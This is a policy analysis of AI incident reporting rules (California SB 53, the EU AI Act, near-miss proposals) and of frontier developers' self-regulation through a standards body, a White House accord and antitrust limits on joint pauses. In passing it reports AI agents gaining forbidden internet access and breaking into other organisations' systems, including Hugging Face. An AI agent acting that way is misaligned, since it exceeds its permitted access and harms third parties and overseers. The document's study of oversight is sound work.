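The narrow definitions were partly a political choice. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin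 (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The public would have learned very little from a report under SB 53 anyway. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use, but does not have to explain the cause. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, in a yearly report starting in 2027.

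In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. Its incident reporting is failing by that standard, because it did not capture the best-documented incident of the year. They also note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, update it every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. They must describe the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the corrective action.

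OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

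The AI Office can demand more information, which gives it one advantage over California. It gained enforcement powers in August. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their summer incidents, after it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the act covers these cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

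### Whether developers should have to report near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Including near misses matters because the forbidden internet access in May was one. If OpenAI had been required to report and explain it, somebody might have connected the two teams' observations before the break-in on 11 July.

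GovAI proposes making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. Several of its other recommendations address problems that the Hugging Face case revealed. OpenAI had lost a tenth of its logs, and Hugging Face could not tell who was attacking it. GovAI recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. It also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents, checks that developers make the fixes they promise, and a trial of safe harbour rules, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

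The Frontier Model Forum had argued the opposite in May 2026, before the attack, saying that voluntary sharing suits near misses better. It says broad legal duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and companies would share less with one another if sharing could oblige them to report to a regulator. The Forum's members would bear the burden of such duties, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the concern about volume is real. Certificate authorities report even harmless formatting errors, but AI agents carry out enormous numbers of tasks, and a rule that covered every odd action could produce far more reports than anyone could read. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent enters a system it has no permission to use.

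The Forum's alternative also has a gap, because Hugging Face is not a member and would not have received a warning sent through the Forum in May.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international approach to reporting AI incidents on 28 October, at a meeting of the European Commission and 22 countries. He modelled it on aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes. Interested countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then pilot secure ways to exchange it. The pilot would also include failures that users notice, which matters because most knowledge about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers. Australia announced its own plan in November.

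Aviation relies on more than good categories, though. In the United States, pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while an independent federal board investigates crashes and can demand evidence. Wong's pilot program would resemble the NASA system, but it would not create an independent body that can demand evidence, a power the outside investigators lacked at OpenAI.

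### Certificate reports and AI reports compared

| Feature | Certificate authorities | SB 53 in California | EU act and code | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any breach of the rules, even a harmless one | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | A "serious incident" | A member's own choice |
| Deadline | 72 hours, then a full report in 14 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, with a final report after the incident is resolved | None |
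| Audience | Everyone | State officials | The AI Office | Other members |
| Root cause | Required | Not required | Required of the code's signatories | Not required |
| Consequence | Browsers may stop trusting the authority | A civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the law | Enforcement by the AI Office | None published |

OpenAI's first disclosure would have met the certificate authorities' 72-hour limit, counting from the alert on 19 July, but its full report would have been more than three weeks late. Both would have been weeks late if counted from May, when staff noticed the forbidden internet access.

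Who reads the reports and what they can do in response matter more than the deadlines. If a certificate authority gives an evasive answer, browser makers see it and can end the authority's business. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, which may get further.

### When a company gains by reporting

Let D be the harm a company suffers from disclosing a failure, through embarrassment and lawsuits, and let E be the greater harm it suffers if others expose a failure it hid. If q is the chance of exposure, a company that cares only about these harms will disclose when D is less than q × E. With invented values of 3 for D and 10 for E, it discloses when q is above 0.3.

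For certificate authorities, public logs raise q and the threat of removal raises E. Both effects fit the rise in self-reporting in the late 2010s. For AI developers, q depends on where the failure happens. A company that finds an intruder in its systems can investigate and publish, as Hugging Face did, but nobody outside a developer can see when an agent breaks into that developer's own network.

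Suppose q is only 0.05 for an internal failure. Safe harbour rules that cut D from 3 to 1 lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1, which is still above q. A concealment penalty that raises E from 10 to 30 would, on its own, also lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. Together they lower it to about 0.03, which is below q, so the company reports. GovAI's safe harbour is therefore likely to work much better alongside a serious penalty than on its own. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size.

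The comparison therefore predicts that developers will promptly disclose most break-ins at other organisations but will be selective about disclosing internal failures. OpenAI's six cases in September count somewhat against this, although it published them while lawmakers and journalists were scrutinising it. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR, which suggests that an outside review can reveal failures before the reviewer has read anything. The prediction would be wrong if several developers kept publishing embarrassing internal failures for years when no law required it and outsiders were not about to discover them.

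### Whether the details are too dangerous to publish

One argument for keeping reports of AI incidents confidential is that they may describe a jailbreak that still works or a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, while a report about a badly formatted certificate doesn't help attackers. Future models may also learn from published reports, as they do from published tests. On this view, confidentiality is a precaution, and the certificate authorities' openness is a poor model for AI companies.

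The best example so far is the joint statement with OpenAI in which Anthropic (2026) announced, on 5 December 2026, that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. This is the news that led EFF to prepare Certbot for a rapid change of algorithms. The companies had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected, and promised to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

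Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The difference between the two announcements is reasonable. A software maker can often repair a flaw in weeks, but a mathematical weakness cannot be repaired, so users have to replace the algorithm, which can take years.

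Secrecy also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the two companies coordinated their statements only after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The public cannot check the claim that there is no immediate threat, though Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was valid.

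The episode shows that fierce rivals can agree on what to disclose when a careless announcement would hurt both. It is weaker evidence of whether they would report their own failures, because the weaknesses were in other people's mathematics and finding them showed how capable the companies' models were. In the terms used above, D was low for both companies, and each knew that the other could publish the discovery.

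Companies have good reason to withhold methods that are dangerous to publish. The certificate system already makes a similar distinction, since Mozilla requires a private notice of serious vulnerabilities in addition to the public report. An AI developer could likewise send the technical details to the affected companies and a government agency, and publish an account of when staff first noticed the problem, which safeguard failed, whom the company told and what it has changed. OpenAI published much of this in August, along with considerable technical detail, after reporting the main software flaw to the software's maker. The questions it kept from METR and Redwood were largely about its own conduct, and answers to most of them would have been little use to an attacker.

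## 2026: AI companies try to write common safety standards

The leading AI developers began to discuss common safety standards in 2026, and by December six companies had promised the White House that they would adopt some. A company gives up very little when it warns its rivals about a jailbreak, but it could give up far more under a common standard, because it might have to delay a model that customers are waiting for.

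By the end of June, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, employees of AI companies published a statement on pacing development, though it could not bind their employers. That month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, since the organisation would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

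### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic had already been discussing a standards body with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal.

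Others in the industry were hostile. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it was irresponsible to predict that AI could destroy humanity. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

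The three companies went ahead without government oversight, hoping to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

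Certifying auditors may be the most useful of these tasks. DigiNotar's auditors lost little by approving it, but an auditor who needs the Authority's approval could lose that approval over a bad audit. Mozilla used this kind of pressure in 2016, when it stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. However, the Authority's founders would be choosing who audits them.

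### The regulator it copies

The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members.

FINRA has three advantages that most trade associations lack. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA can inspect, fine and expel its members, and an expelled firm generally can't keep dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

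| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by federal law | Voluntary |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves them | The Authority would write them |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | Outside auditors whom the Authority certifies |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Supervision | The SEC | None |

Voluntary membership limits any penalty the Authority might adopt. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model that has failed the Authority's test. If the fine were $50 million, the developer could pay it and still gain $450 million. Raising the fine to $600 million wouldn't help much, because the developer could resign and stay in business, whereas a broker who resigns from FINRA has to give up the business.

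Government supervision also guards against the danger Gomez described. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that unfairly favours large brokers, but nobody would have that power over an Authority rule that favoured its three founders.

FINRA's powers don't guarantee success. Its examiners inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, although he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not regulate.

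### The White House accord

Zuckerberg had an alternative. At a state dinner in late September he talked with the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, and he then circulated a one-page draft, which Huang helped to promote (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each company made four commitments:

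- to adopt technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- to give internal staff enough authority to oversee those controls
- to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work
- to have a committee of its board review the reports of the internal and external auditors

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and rent out the data centres where other developers run their models. Cohere did not sign either.

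The accord contains no penalties and originally had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text doesn't provide for companies to police each other, since every commitment concerns a company's own staff, auditor and board. It says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

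The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). This helps explain why six rivals could agree within about a week, when the talks about a standards body had gone on longer and left enforcement open. Meta also acted like the firm in Farrell and Saloner's model that ships a design while the others are still in committee. But the accord and the Authority are compatible, because the accord calls for independent auditors but doesn't specify who qualifies, and the Authority could certify them.

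### The December deadlines

The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and knows the FINRA model well because he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

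On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
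| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. Each company will write its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had met a very weak one. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same flaw.

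The internal teams will help only if executives listen to them. OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company had ignored them, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A board committee that hears directly from such staff could help, provided its members are independent of the chief executive.

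### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, whatever the justification.

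A common test method doesn't restrict output, because each company still decides when to release its models and what to charge. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead concludes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that testing one another's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The antitrust risk grows if companies also exchange release dates or pricing plans, which could help them avoid competing.

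The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and standards bodies extra protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and those that notify the government in advance face smaller damages. If a court found that an agreement had cost customers $100 million, the customers could normally collect three times that amount, but only the $100 million from a body that had given notice.

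The Standards Authority might not qualify for this protection. The law covers standards bodies that have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process, and a group of three companies may lack these. Even if the Authority did qualify, the law would protect only the Authority and not the companies that take part in it.

Companies can break the law by misusing a standards body. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. A plastics manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability. The Authority would run a similar risk if its founders wrote tests that only their own models could pass.

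### Why a joint pause is riskier

An agreement to stop developing or releasing models is, on its face, an agreement to restrict output. Felstead examines four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and then other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

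| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Uncertain, because one company's failure still stops another's work |
| A law requires the pause | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

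OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it raises a similar problem. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting the other company would presumably require that company's consent. The two promises together could then amount to an illegal agreement.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, points out that nobody will trust a pause without firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating. But those same features would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

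A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

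Felstead proposes several remedies. New guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether to replace them. A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a plan. Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015, or permit pauses with narrow triggers and time limits. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would be the cleanest solution, though he doesn't expect one soon. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

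His analysis explains the absence of a joint pause better than it explains the slow progress on testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. The law may not be the main obstacle even to a pause, because a company that stops work while others continue could lose its lead.

Browser makers avoid most of this difficulty by writing common rules together but deciding separately which certificate authorities to trust. The Standards Authority could likewise publish test results and let customers or cloud providers make their own decisions. If its members agreed to cut off a rival that failed, the rival could accuse them of a boycott. The New York Stock Exchange lost such a case in 1963, after making its members cut their wire connections to two Texas brokers without giving the brokers a reason or a hearing.

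A developer can also hold back a model on its own, which raises no antitrust question. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord.

### The argument over self-regulation

The companies present the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept, and Huang said innovation and safety do not conflict. Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

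This case has some merit. Developers know their models best, they can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law, and certificate authorities were more likely to follow rules they had helped write. But METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that complexity is also a reason to give outside inspectors better access.

Critics doubt that the companies will act against their own interests. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The computer scientist Robin Jia pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved.

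Gomez complains instead that the large developers will write rules that suit themselves. He competes with them, so he has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. A test that costs $10 million to run would hardly affect Google but could keep a small company out of the market. The Authority could therefore be too weak to restrain its founders and still burden their smaller competitors.

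### Pressure from voters, courts and Congress

Public opinion gave the companies a reason to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Lawsuits add to the pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If courts make developers pay for what their agents do, following a recognised standard could become a useful defence, which would give the companies a reason to adopt one regardless of what the White House did.

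Three bills before Congress in December 2026, known as SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, put less pressure on the companies than their timing suggests, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Trump also opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Johnson said in September that consensus in the House had been "elusive".

Even an unlikely bill can encourage voluntary standards. Suppose a law would cost a company $1 billion and has a 30% chance of passing, and a voluntary standard would lower that chance to 10%. The standard would then save the company an expected $200 million, even if it didn't make the company's models safer. King and Lenox saw the same danger in the chemical industry.

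### The six conditions applied to safety standards

| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Shared loss | Partly: the hacking incidents damaged trust in the whole industry, but a cautious company can still win customers from a careless one |
| Profit elsewhere | No: a strict standard would delay the product that most of these companies depend on |
| Settled patents | Mostly irrelevant: antitrust law is the bigger legal problem |
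| Checkable compliance | Partly: a company can easily prove that it has hired an auditor, but not that its controls work |
| Power to exclude | No: neither the accord nor the plan for the Authority provides it |
| Outside pressure | Yes, from the public, the courts and some states, but the White House has promised not to restrict AI development |

Safety standards meet the second condition less well than shared evaluations do. A company can run a common test and release its model whatever the result, so it risks little more than embarrassment, but a standard that determines whether the model may be released puts the company's main income at risk. The accord avoids this problem by leaving the release decision to each company, which is probably why Zuckerberg could get six signatures.

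### Who could play the browser's part

Google could drop Entrust from Chrome because it lost very little by doing so. Affected websites bought certificates elsewhere, and Chrome's users hardly noticed. A gatekeeper for AI would also need to be able to refuse a model without losing much.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cloud provider would lose $1 billion in profit by refusing to host a model, and $10 billion if the model caused a disaster. Refusing makes financial sense only if the provider thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%. For a bank that could switch to another model for $1 million and would lose $50 million in a disaster, the threshold is 2%.

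Cloud providers could technically enforce a safety standard by refusing to run models that violate it. But Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so blocking those companies' models would harm their own investments. Google and Meta also run their models in their own data centres, where no outside provider could stop them.

**Chip makers** are worse placed. Nvidia would be turning away some of its largest customers, and Google designs its own chips. Chip makers also sell their chips before the model exists, so they can't base a refusal on the model's test results. They could only punish a developer for past behaviour, and the developer would keep the chips it already had.

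**Insurers** lose only a premium when they turn someone down, and they have helped enforce safety standards before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid to test electrical equipment, work that grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on household appliances. Those insurers could study thousands of fires, but insurers today have little experience of accidents caused by AI agents, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it is unclear which laws apply to some of the harms. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless a law or its customers require it.

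**Large customers** can refuse a model fairly easily if a competitor sells one about as good. But each has limited influence because it buys only a small part of a developer's output, whereas one decision by Google affects most web users. A hundred banks that each insisted on the same certificate could have a similar effect. Deciding separately, as browser makers do, would lower their antitrust risk. A government agency that buys AI for many departments could apply much of the same pressure through a single contract rule.

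**Governments** are the strongest candidates, because they can ban a model and don't depend on its sales. The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine one that doesn't comply. If the Commission used that power, European businesses would lose access to the model, but few of the developers are European, so companies outside Europe would lose most of the profit.

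The American government would find it harder to refuse a model. Trump sees AI as a race with China that America must win, and said on the day of the accord that he would never stifle the technology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. Congress could make membership of the Standards Authority compulsory, as it did for brokers, and have a federal agency supervise the Authority. The Authority would then have the power to exclude, which it now lacks, but Congress has not managed to pass that kind of law.

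How much a customer or government loses by refusing a model also depends on how close the competition is. Several developers now sell models of broadly similar ability, so anyone who rejects one can use another. If one company moved well ahead of the rest, everyone would lose much more by refusing its model, at the very time when an effective gatekeeper might matter most.
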